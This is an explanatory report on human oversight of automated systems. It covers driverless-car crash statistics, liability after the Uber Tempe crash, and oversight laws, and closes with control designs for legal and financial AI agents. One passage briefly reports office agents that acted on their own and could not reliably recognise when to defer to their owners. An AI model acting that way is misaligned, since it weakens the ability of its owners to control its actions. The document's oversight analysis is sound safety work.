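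*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a newer check, still a preprint, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. Regulators required driverless companies to report even trivial contact, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the reports of 736 crashes from several companies and kept the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. These included 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles. For the human crash rate, the researchers used police records and official mileage estimates for the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

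| Crashes per million miles, 2021–2024 | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four cities | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| Crashes with injuries, all four cities | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |

Waymo had only two of these crashes in Austin, too few to show much about its safety there. None of the 64 crashes was fatal, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of avoiding a fatal crash.

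The main weakness is that the researchers relied on their own judgement of which crashes a reasonable person would report. They excluded 308 driverless Waymo crashes as too minor. About 139 of those, or 45%, would have to be counted for Waymo's rate to match the human rate. Across all the companies, 16% of the excluded crashes had some police involvement. Counting 16% of Waymo's excluded crashes would still leave its rate about 44% below the human rate.

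The companies also wrote the crash descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model judge similar reports from the descriptions alone. The model rated 18% of the crashes with deployed airbags as not worth reporting because their descriptions didn't mention the airbags. Teoh and colleagues avoided this error by using the separate airbag records.

Injury figures make driverless cars look safer than they are because many of the cars are empty. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. Jang found that 28% of the more severe driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. Among driverless cars with people inside, the share was 44%, so empty cars explained about two-fifths of the gap.

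The choice of human benchmark greatly affects how safe autonomous cars appear. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues calculate a rate of 1.27 per million miles for human drivers, while Waymo uses 6.71. Waymo's figure gives more weight to the streets its cars use and adds an estimate for unreported crashes. Waymo's cars had 0.67 per million miles in the city by the company's own broader count of injuries. That is 90% below Waymo's benchmark but only 47% below the one from Teoh and colleagues.

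Average drivers also include people who are drunk or tired, and many drive old cars. To account for the age of the cars, an insurance comparison covering 25.3 million Waymo miles looked at people driving the latest vehicles with driver assistance. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than they did, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). A New York group compared Waymo with the city's for-hire drivers and found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes but more that were serious or fatal. Miller (2026) disputes this. Waymo's own figures imply only about three serious-injury crashes in 271 million miles, so the result could depend on how researchers classify a handful of cases.

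Together these studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on the city streets where they operated, but they don't justify removing the driver from other companies' cars. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* objects to pooling data from different companies because it hides Waymo's better record, but pooling could also hide a worse one. Other companies don't publish the mileage researchers would need to check their records. A bill Senator Markey introduced in January 2026 would require them to report it, according to his office (2026).

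### Why counting interventions misleads

Because crashes are rare while a safety driver is on board, another possible measure is how often the driver takes over. California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report these takeovers, called disengagements, every year, along with the miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, a 2026 preprint, uses the mileage to estimate exposure over 23.4 million autonomous miles, but the disengagement counts are much harder to interpret.

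Suppose two companies each run the same software for 10,000 miles, and it makes ten dangerous mistakes in each fleet. One company tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, and they do so 50 times, catching all ten mistakes. The other tells its drivers to wait until danger is obvious, and they take over eight times, missing two mistakes. The second company reports about a sixth as many disengagements, although its testing was more dangerous. An operator who watches television, as Uber's did in Tempe, may also report few disengagements before a crash.

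Companies also have some freedom to decide which takeovers count as safety-related, and they can lower their takeover rate by testing on easy roads. A better method is to simulate what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over, and count the collisions. Its accuracy depends on how realistically the simulation predicts other people's reactions. Once there is no driver in the car, remote interventions could provide a similar measure, but companies have refused to disclose how often these happen.

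Crash counts have a related problem when a driver takes over just before impact. Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 system that customers must supervise. Tesla counts a crash against it only if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, while the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. In a June 2026 letter to the road safety regulator, Senators Markey and Blumenthal complained about this difference (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

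If a Tesla drifts towards a barrier and its driver grabs the wheel, swerves and hits a tree eight seconds later, Tesla's measure leaves the crash out. But the 30-second rule can include a crash that the driver caused entirely by herself after switching the system off. Neither rule can establish what caused a crash. Teoh and colleagues read each crash description and counted the crash as automated if a supervisor took over to avoid an imminent collision. This method is more accurate but slow. Tesla could at least publish its results under both rules, so that outsiders could see how much the choice of rule changes them.

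The senators have stronger objections to the comparison itself. They say Tesla compared its own crashes in which airbags deployed with national crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a broader group that includes many milder ones. It also compared its cars with the average US fleet, which is much older. Both choices make Tesla look safer. Its count also misses any severe crash that destroys the equipment that would have reported it, which has the same effect. The letter doesn't show how large the combined effect is.

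### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

AI agents are often much less reliable than their best results suggest. The top model in Vals AI's legal research test, for example, answered just over half of the questions completely correctly. If it always gets the same questions right, a firm can learn which kinds to give it. If it has roughly an even chance on every question, the firm has to check every answer. Only repeated attempts at the same questions can show which is true.

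Some benchmarks allow several attempts at a task and count it as solved if any of them succeeds, but a company that runs a monthly payroll needs it to be right every month. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt succeeds at least once in three tries 87.5% of the time, but succeeds in all three only 12.5% of the time.

τ-bench, a customer service benchmark from 2024, measured the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time. An agent built on GPT-4o completed about 60% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% when it had to succeed on all eight attempts. With the same 60% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have completed fewer than 2% of the tasks all eight times, so it was reliable on some tasks and erratic on others. GPT-4o is now old, so the size of the gap is out of date, but a buyer can run the same test on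 a current agent.

Small tests can't establish high reliability. An agent with a perfect score on Harvey's 120 legal tasks could still fail up to one in 40 similar tasks, by the 3/n rule.

### Withdrawing supervision from an agent

A company can begin with shadow running, in which the agent processes real invoices but can't pay them, while a clerk does the work as usual without seeing the agent's answers. Someone else examines each case where the two disagree, since either may be wrong. This costs little, and the agent's mistakes can't lose the company money. It will miss mistakes that the clerk and the agent share, and it can't show how suppliers or forgers will behave once they know software is approving the payments.

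The cost rule for reviews gives a rough idea of how much evidence the company needs next. Review stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below about (c + fk)/(rL), where L is the possible loss, r the clerk's catch rate, c the cost of a review and fk the average cost of her wrongful refusals. Showing that the rate is that low takes about

n = 3rL/(c + fk)

clean payments. With the clerk from the earlier example, who catches 70% of mistakes at a total cost of about $16 a payment, that means about 260 clean payments before the agent may pay $2,000 invoices alone. For $20,000 invoices it means 2,600, and for $1 million invoices 131,000. Few companies will ever make that many payments of $1 million, so a person should keep approving them. Clean small payments are weak evidence about large ones, which attract more fraud.

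After that, the clerk can check a random sample. In 1943 Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Labs, published a plan for factory inspection that adjusts the amount of checking automatically. In a version for payments, the clerk might check everything until she has seen 300 correct payments in a row, and then check a random 5%. As soon as she finds a mistake, she goes back to checking everything. The table shows the long-run results if she recognises every mistake in the payments she checks.

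| Agent's error rate | Share of payments she checks | Wrong payments that get through, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7% | 9 |
| 1% | 52% | 48 |
| 2% | 96% | 8 |

A good agent moves to light supervision, and a bad one rarely leaves full review. The worst results come from a mediocre agent, which passes the initial check often enough to make half its payments under light sampling. If its error rate is 1%, it makes an average of 2,000 payments before the sample catches a mistake. A company that can't accept this should require a longer clean run or a larger sample. It also needs to plant errors to test the clerk, because a tired clerk who misses mistakes would keep the agent under light supervision. Developers who gradually stop reading permission prompts also reduce supervision, but without evidence that the agent has improved.

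Each model update needs another test. The company can run the old and new versions on the same past invoices, including known forgeries, and have someone examine every case where their answers differ. If the new version corrects eight old mistakes but makes three new ones, its average score improves, but one of the new mistakes could be approving a forged invoice that the old version would have stopped. The clerk should then check every payment again until she has seen another 300 correct ones. At $15 per check, this costs at least $4,500 per update, so a company may reasonably skip updates that offer little benefit.

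## Who is responsible when human oversight fails?

In September 2020, prosecutors in Arizona charged Rafaela Vasquez, the operator of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, with negligent homicide, but they never charged Uber. On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence could become a misdemeanour if she completes the probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

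Prosecutors had cleared Uber first. The local county attorney's office had worked with the company, so it passed the case to another county's prosecutor, Sheila Polk. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no reasons. She returned the case for further review and recommended expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see.

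At the sentencing, the prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The two sides also disagreed about what she had been looking at. Her lawyers said she was looking at Uber's messaging program on a work phone while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The NTSB had concluded that she was looking at her personal phone. Because she pleaded guilty, there was no trial to test either account or examine how far Uber's decisions had caused the crash.

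The NTSB blamed both Vasquez and Uber. Its chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first, ISHN reports. But the NTSB investigates accidents to prevent more of them, and it can't punish anyone.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, despite having limited control over it. This protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it. Elish wrote about Tempe before prosecutors charged Vasquez. Within days of the crash, the city's police chief had said that Uber was probably not at fault and had declined to rule out charges against the operator.

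Elish's clearest example of this is the aircraft autopilot. Under certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. If the pilot takes over in time but then loses control of the aircraft, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot is left to blame. Elish applies this reasoning to Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. The driver of a Level 3 car could be blamed in the same way if investigators asked only whether the car had given her ten seconds to take over.

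The system can also mislead the person overseeing it. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor. Their control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the tank they used to estimate it misled them. A presidential commission nevertheless wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

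Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits were against its manufacturer. The technicians couldn't see that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had traced the fault before the public heard about it. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after accidents that become public immediately.

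The Tempe crash fits the idea only partly. According to the NTSB, Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not merely because the software had misclassified something. Vasquez therefore had to tolerate the car's ordinary mistakes and still recognise a dangerous one within seconds, without an alert. But only she controlled where she looked. She spent a third of the drive looking down, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to respond.

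Elish's concept is more useful for explaining what happened to Uber, which controlled the staffing, the alerts and the supervision. The NTSB described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, and Uber already knew that some of its operators used their phones. An employer that knows how people tend to fail at a job shares responsibility when someone fails in that way. This doesn't settle whether Uber committed a crime, and Elish's article is about public blame, not legal liability.

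### Can a rule requiring oversight make things worse?

A legislature that requires human oversight may give an unreliable system more credibility than it deserves. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

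Green's first objection is that people can't reliably do what these policies assume:

- An agency can avoid a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk approve each one without reading it.
- Officials with discretion often use it badly. Police in London believed that a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they really were. Judges in several parts of the United States made the opposite mistake and often detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended for release.
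- None of the documents defines "meaningful". They suggest that overseers should be free to disagree with the algorithm, but those judges already were.

His second objection follows from the first. If people can't correct an algorithm's mistakes, promising that they will makes it easier to adopt a bad algorithm. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin both allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing, reasoning that judges could decide how much weight to give them. The Wisconsin court acknowledged that the scores were imperfect. When a decision later turns out to be wrong, the agency and the software's seller can blame the official who had the final say.

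Green doesn't want to leave these decisions to machines. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why it needs an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without democratic approval. This might delay useful tools as well as harmful ones, but it puts the burden of proof on the agency.

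### Three replies to Green

Oversight can be designed and tested. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three goals, each harder than the last: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and getting people and AI to do better together than either would alone. An arrangement may achieve the first without the others. Results also vary greatly with the design. People who approved a short list of everyday actions caught far more bad ones than people who clicked through a long series of harmless commands. Green himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. These results count against the claim that oversight always fails, but they support Green's demand for evidence before anyone relies on it.

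A person can also hear an individual case and correct a mistake in it. Suppose a program stops a woman's benefits because it has confused her with someone of the same name who has a job. She calls the office and sends her documents, and an official restores the payments. The official didn't have to find one error among thousands, because the woman pointed it out. Green accepts that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics or context. But he objects that a right to review puts the work on people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom don't know they have that right or can't afford to wait. An agency could reduce that harm by continuing the payments until somebody has heard the appeal.

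The third reply is that someone must have the authority to stop the system. A manager who can switch off the benefits program after ten similar complaints doesn't need to catch every mistake herself. Knight Capital's losses grew for 45 minutes partly because it had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. This reply is the hardest to dismiss because it doesn't require anyone to stay alert through thousands of routine decisions. But it works only if the complaints reach the manager and her employer doesn't punish her for stopping the system unnecessarily.

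### Meaningful human control

The debate over autonomous weapons produced a stricter standard than having a person present, called "meaningful human control". The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). Governments have discussed it at the United Nations since 2014 but have not agreed on a definition, and the United States has criticised the term as subjective.

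In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two tests, tracking and tracing. They drew on a theory that people are morally responsible for an action if it comes from their own decision process and that process responds to reasons. A system passes the tracking test if its behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it. It passes the tracing test if at least one of those people understands what the system can do and recognises their own responsibility for its effects.

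Uber's car failed the tracking test. Its designers would all have wanted it to brake for a woman crossing the road, but they hadn't designed the software to expect pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Tracing is harder to judge, because it isn't clear that anyone both understood the whole danger and had responsibility for it. Vasquez knew that she was supposed to intervene, while the engineers who had suppressed the emergency braking knew how much depended on her. Uber had given the duties of a safety manager to its head of operations, who had no experience of safety management, according to the NTSB.

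Neither test requires a person at the wheel, and a car that has one could still fail both. A driverless taxi could pass if it responds to the reasons that matter and a manager who understands its limits takes responsibility for it. But the tests don't specify how many situations a system must handle correctly, or how well the responsible person must understand it, so they would probably be easier to use as questions in an investigation than as a standard in court.

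### Whom the law makes answerable

Traffic law written for human drivers can leave nobody responsible when a driverless car breaks it. In September 2025, a police officer in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn but could only notify the company. AutoSpies' *New California Law Allow Police To Ticket Robotaxi Companies For Traffic Violations* reports that new rules let police cite the company from July 2026.

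Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility from the person in the driving seat to a company. While an authorised self-driving feature is on, that person, the "user-in-charge", can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives. She must still be fit to drive and respond to a request to take over, and her immunity ends when the time allowed for the handover runs out. The company behind the feature, the "authorised self-driving entity", has continuing duties to keep the car safe and legal, and regulators can fine it or withdraw its authorisation. If a car travels with nobody on board who can take over, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems.

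To get authorisation, the company must show that the car can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The government must write safety principles for this test that aim to make such cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company also commits a crime if it withholds safety information from regulators or gives them false safety information. The government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

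This design prevents a company from claiming that its car drives itself and then blaming the user for not watching. But it wouldn't have protected Vasquez, because the immunity covers only authorised features and she was supervising a test car that depended on her for safety. A driver using a Level 2 system has no immunity either.

Germany took a different approach in its 2021 law on autonomous driving, which allows Level 4 vehicles in approved areas. Each vehicle needs a technical supervisor, a qualified person who can remotely switch it off and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously, but must assess the situation when it signals that it needs help, and contact the passengers if it has stopped in a safe state. The manufacturer must show the federal vehicle authority that the vehicle can reach that state by itself and will not carry out an instruction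 that would endanger people.

The German law gives a particular person the authority to stop the vehicle, but she could also become a moral crumple zone. Suppose a supervisor wrongly approves a manoeuvre past a school bus because her employer expects an answer within 30 seconds. The vehicle's keeper must insure her against claims for damages, but insurance can't protect her from prosecution. An investigator would need to examine the employer's targets as well as her answer.

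The EU's AI Act covers high-risk uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires the company that develops such a system, its provider, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
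- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state.

The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An amendment in 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

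Article 14 is better than most of the policies Green surveyed because it names automation bias and requires a way to stop the system. But people who know about automation bias can still be affected by it, just as developers who knew about security incidents still approved agents' actions without close review. For some uses of remote biometric identification, the Act also requires two people to confirm each match. If both trust the system too much, as the police in London did, they may confirm the same wrong match.

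| Law | Who is answerable | What a company must show | Must it show that overseers catch errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | The authorised company, and a licensed operator if nobody on board can take over | The car drives safely and legally by itself | Not in the Act, though licensing rules could require it |
| Germany | The manufacturer, the keeper and the technical supervisor | The vehicle can stop safely and refuse dangerous instructions, and its supervisor is qualified | No |
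| EU | The system's provider and the organisation using it | Overseers are able to understand, override and stop the system | Not explicitly |

None of the three laws sets a minimum catch rate. This matters less for a car that is safe without human help, because the company has to prove that the car itself is safe. It matters more under the AI Act, where human oversight is meant to reduce the remaining risks. A provider might try to comply with a clear screen, a training course and a stop button, without measuring whether anyone uses them in time. Regulators could reasonably ask for more, because the Act requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and Gaube and colleagues define effectiveness by the reduction in harm.

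After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing operators' inattention before they test on public roads. But having a plan doesn't ensure that people follow it, and Uber had already banned phones and installed cameras before the crash. The state could also ask companies to report how often operators looked away and how quickly they responded to simulated emergencies on a test track.

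A similar test would work for an AI agent that screens job applicants. Before using it, the employer could plant 100 realistic errors in its recommendations and count how many the reviewers correct. If they corrected 70, their true rate would probably be between about 60% and 78%. The employer would have to repeat the test as the work changed.

Cihon argues in *Chilling autonomy* that, for agents outside the high-risk categories, existing laws on liability, consumer protection and cyber crime can already push developers towards appropriate human oversight. Test results would be useful in such cases because they show what an employer had reason to expect. If a company knows that its reviewers catch only 14% of dangerous actions and still relies on them, it can't fairly blame the next miss on an individual reviewer.

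## Which lessons transfer from vehicles and robots to legal and financial agents?

Companies have supervised self-driving cars and warehouse robots for longer than office agents, so a law firm or finance department may want to copy what worked. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher who advised the US road safety regulator, makes the broadest case for doing so in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She argues that the AI in cars works on the same principles as language models. Both make statistical guesses from past data, so both fail in ways that are hard to predict, especially when the world differs from that data.

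Cummings intends the lessons in *Deploying AI* for "any kind of algorithmic decision maker". In March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected correct laser readings. A legal agent could make a similar mistake by applying the rule for an ordinary lease to an unusual one.

The shared statistical method is a good reason to expect surprises from office agents, but it doesn't show how often they will happen or how much harm they will do. Cummings's 2025 paper, *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, ranks uses of AI partly by how likely a failure is to injure or kill someone. She considers generative AI too unreliable for any safety-critical system but arguably mature enough for back-office work. Her scale leaves out financial and legal harm, so a lost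 pension or a missed appeal hardly counts.

In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says that AI in the physical world has no "refresh" button. A legal or financial agent can redo a draft, but it may not be able to reverse a completed bank transfer.

### Four kinds of work compared

The entries below are broad judgements about typical tasks.

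| | Driving | Warehouse work | Legal work | Financial work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time before harm | Seconds | Under a second near people, minutes or hours for a misplaced item | Usually hours or days, until someone files or sends the work | Milliseconds in trading, hours or days for most payments |
| Safe fallback | Often, but a stopped car can block a road | Nearly always: stop in place | Leave the draft unsent, unless a deadline is close | Hold the payment, though open trading positions remain at risk |
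| Reversibility | None for an injury | High for a dropped item, none for an injury | High for a draft, low for a filed or disclosed document | High before release, often low afterwards |
| How soon errors show | At once for a crash | Usually within minutes | Days to years | Minutes in trading, months for small overpayments, years for bad advice |
| Clarity of operating limits | Fairly high: roads, speed, weather | High: a prepared floor | Low: a case can turn into a different kind of case | High for amounts and accounts, low for advice |
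| Cost of checking | High: constant attention | Low: seconds for each request | High: hours for a brief | Low for matching an invoice, high for advice |
| Exposure to deliberate deception | Low | Low | Moderate: opponents and false documents | High: forged invoices and changed bank details |

A legal or financial agent can usually wait, so a person does not have to take over within seconds. A lawyer can read the file later that day and consult a colleague. Research on how fast drivers take back control therefore has little bearing on her, although she still has to work out what the agent has done. Waiting can also cause harm, because a court may reject a late appeal and a late payment may breach a contract.

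Some legal and financial actions, like collisions, can't be fully undone. A lawyer can withdraw a document she filed by mistake, but she can't make the other side forget it. A company that pays the wrong account may depend on a bank freezing the money in time. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether an action is reversible depends on the action itself, not on who authorises it. A manager's approval therefore makes a transfer legitimate but doesn't make the money easier to recover.

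An agent's mistakes can also go unnoticed for months. If an agent puts a faulty renewal clause in a contract, nobody may notice until the renewal date a year later, and by then the agent may have used the clause in 200 other contracts.

The remaining large difference is deception. Pedestrians seldom try to fool a car, but forgers look for a method that gets past the agent and then use it again. An agent's record on genuine invoices is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle forged ones.

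### Lessons that transfer whole

The rule against relying on a passive monitor applies in any workplace, because it comes from the limits of human attention. In a simulator experiment that Cummings describes in Physics Today's *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer* (2026), people's brain activity fell on average after about 20 minutes, even though they were doing the driving. Someone who only watches an agent read contracts has less to keep her alert, and no crash will reveal what she missed. An office can follow this rule more easily than a carmaker because most office work can wait. The office can ask a person to approve a few important actions and let her do something else in between.

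As on the road, a human answer shouldn't remove a safeguard in an office. In Austin, a remote worker's wrong answer led a stopped Waymo to pass a loading school bus. Suppose a payment agent notices that a supplier has a new bank account and asks a clerk whether the change is genuine. The clerk has read the same forged letter as the agent, so she says yes. Her answer should only move the payment on to the next check, such as a phone call to the supplier. This matters even more in finance than on the road, because a forger can deceive the person as well as the machine.

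Someone must still be able to correct a faulty check, for instance when the company's record of an account is out of date. A second employee can verify the new details and update the record, so that the payment passes without anyone turning off the check.

### Lessons that need changes

Operating limits are harder to define for an agent than for a car. A car can measure its speed and location, and a payment system can check an amount or account number just as reliably. But no simple test can confine an agent to "straightforward leases", because someone has to read a lease to know whether it is straightforward. A lease dispute can also become an insolvency case if the tenant runs out of money. Firms should therefore limit a legal agent mainly by action, such as reading, drafting, sending or filing, and have a lawyer decide which cases it receives.

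These limits also need to change with the agent's tools. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A change to the agent's tools or working environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it.

Letting a robot ask specific questions works well in a warehouse, where it can detect a failed grasp and a person can see the answer in a photograph. Office agents are worse at noticing that they need help. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that sent email and managed files by themselves but couldn't reliably recognise when to defer to their owner. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that agents in high-stakes work ask for clarification or abstain when unsure. Because an agent may not notice that it needs help, rules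 outside the agent still have to trigger some of the questions.

The agent must also ask someone a fraudster doesn't control. If a forged email announces a new bank account and the agent checks by replying to that email, the forger will confirm the account.

Staffing for simultaneous requests is easier in an office, where the rush is often predictable. Suppose a manager spends 15 minutes reviewing each of 40 payments a month. Spread over 20 working days, they take her half an hour a day, but if all 40 arrive on the last day, they take ten hours. She will then miss deadlines or stop reading carefully. One waiting payment doesn't usually hold up another, whereas the robotaxis waiting for help in San Francisco's blackout blocked streets. The company can therefore sort requests by deadline and have its agents submit them early, which costs less than hiring for the busiest day. It still needs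 reserve staff for surprises, such as a court ruling that affects the same clause in 3,000 contracts.

Stops that work without human attention are easier to build for software than for vehicles. An agent that doesn't have the password for filing documents can't file one. Unnecessary stops also do less damage in software, since a payment stopped by mistake is usually only delayed. Although nobody knows the exact number, Cummings says that false detections have caused twice as many self-driving crashes as missed objects have, because a car that brakes for nothing may be hit from behind.

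An office needs to add a time limit to each stop. When it stops, the agent should record the point at which further delay would become harmful and alert a named person well before then. It should also list the steps it has completed, since Passi and Singh warn that a pause button is of little help to someone who can't tell what the agent has done.

Reducing supervision in stages needs the most adjustment, because errors in office work appear late. Suppose an agent has made 500 payments a month for nine months without a known mistake, but mistakes can take six months to appear. Only the 1,500 payments from the first three months can be counted as error-free. By the 3/n rule, they give an upper bound on the error rate of one in 500, while counting all 4,500 would wrongly give one in 1,500. The company can get evidence sooner by having someone thoroughly check a sample of recent payments.

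A fraudster may also wait until the company relaxes its checks, so the company should keep verifying new bank accounts however good the agent's record is. It can let the agent pay known suppliers without approval and still require approval for payments to anyone else, whereas a robotaxi company has to remove its supervisor from the whole job at once.

### Why driving levels fit agents poorly

The six SAE levels of driving automation don't transfer well, although several researchers have borrowed them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt them into a scale from no autonomy to full autonomy, where a system can perform every task without oversight. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the SAE levels as evidence that such a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice. A shared vocabulary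 would help buyers and regulators compare products.

The levels of automation cause confusion even for cars. PAVE's *Safe Autonomy* explains that a higher level isn't necessarily safer and that the scale reflects an engineer's view more than a driver's. An article in Technology and Society calls the levels misleading.

A single autonomy level poorly describes an agent that may draft freely but needs approval to send. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) tested a similar agent, which sent messages by itself but waited for the user's approval when it detected sensitive information.

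SAE assigns its levels to features rather than whole cars, so each of an agent's actions could have its own level. That answers the first objection, but the definitions still don't fit. The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 depends on who must bring a moving vehicle to a safe state. Sending a letter involves no equivalent task, because the letter is in a safe state until it is sent and nobody can return it to that state afterwards.

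Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Separating Capability from Permission*, based on their work at ExxonMobil. They argue that scales modelled on driving tend to combine what a system can do with what an organisation should let it do. Companies already separate the two for staff. For example, an employee who could negotiate a contract alone may still need someone else to sign it. Zheng and colleagues first assess an agent's capability, which sets an upper limit on its autonomy. The company then chooses how much autonomy to allow based on the possible harm, whether the action is reversible and who is accountable. The team describes a data-engineering agent that the company deliberately kept below the level its capability allowed.

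Feng and colleagues define their own five levels by the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The same agent with the same tools can work at any of them. This suits offices better, but the approver's role depends on the agent recognising which actions are consequential, which they acknowledge may be difficult. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends choosing autonomy separately for each class of task, at the point where expected harm and the cost of review balance, so an office agent would have a list of permissions instead of a single level.

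Buyers may struggle to find out whether a product supports such a list. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 papers and other public documents about agents. Forty clearly described the tools an agent could use, and 37 described how to monitor it or trace its actions. Only six clearly showed a check before a consequential action, two explained how to repair the effects of a mistake, and one explained how an affected person could challenge an action. One researcher did the main classification. The products may also have controls that the documents don't mention, so the counts are evidence of poor documentation, not of how many agents lack these controls.

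### An agent that pays a settlement

Suppose a furniture company agrees to pay a former supplier $180,000 within 30 days to end a lawsuit. The supplier must first sign a release giving up its claim. An agent prepares the payment and can send it once two people approve it.

| Step | Who does it | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the agreement and extract the amount, payee, deadline and conditions | Agent alone | A missing signature or an unclear term |
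| Compare the bank details with the agreement and the company's records | Agent alone | Any difference |
| Phone the supplier to confirm the account | Finance employee | No confirmation |
| Prepare the payment in the bank's system | Agent alone | A payment already made for the same settlement |
| Approve the payment as legally due | Lawyer | A refusal or no answer |
| Approve the amount and account | Second finance employee | A refusal or no answer |
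| Send the payment and record the bank's confirmation | Agent, through software that checks both approvals | Any change since the approvals |

The agent can read, compare and prepare without approval because the company can correct any of this work before money moves. The finance employee makes the phone call even if the details match, because a forger may have altered the agreement itself. She uses a number the company had on file before the dispute.

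The two approvers answer different questions, so they are less likely to make the same mistake. The three people who approved Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders all made the same one. Mitchell and colleagues also say that an overseer shouldn't benefit from approving the agent's work. A lawyer whose bonus depends on closing the case this month would therefore be a poor choice.

The approval screen should show the exact payment instead of the agent's summary. Shi and DiFranzo recommend this for purchases and bookings, and they want the independent check to use authoritative records. The lawyer sees the payment clause from the signed agreement and the supplier's signed release. She types in the amount from the clause before the screen shows the agent's figure. The second finance employee sees the payee's legal name, the full account number, who confirmed it by phone and any change since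 the agreement. Both see the deadline and a warning that the company may not be able to recover the money.

If these checks cost $60 in staff time and catch 70% of wrong payments, they are worth doing when the chance of losing the whole amount exceeds about one in 2,100. The approvers are also unlikely to develop the fatigue that constant permission prompts cause, because settlements are rare.

The software sends the payment with a unique reference number. If the agent crashes and restarts, the software finds that number and blocks a second payment. The supplier receives the number and the name of a person to call if the money doesn't arrive. If the money has gone to the wrong account, that person contacts the bank immediately, because paying again wouldn't recover the money.

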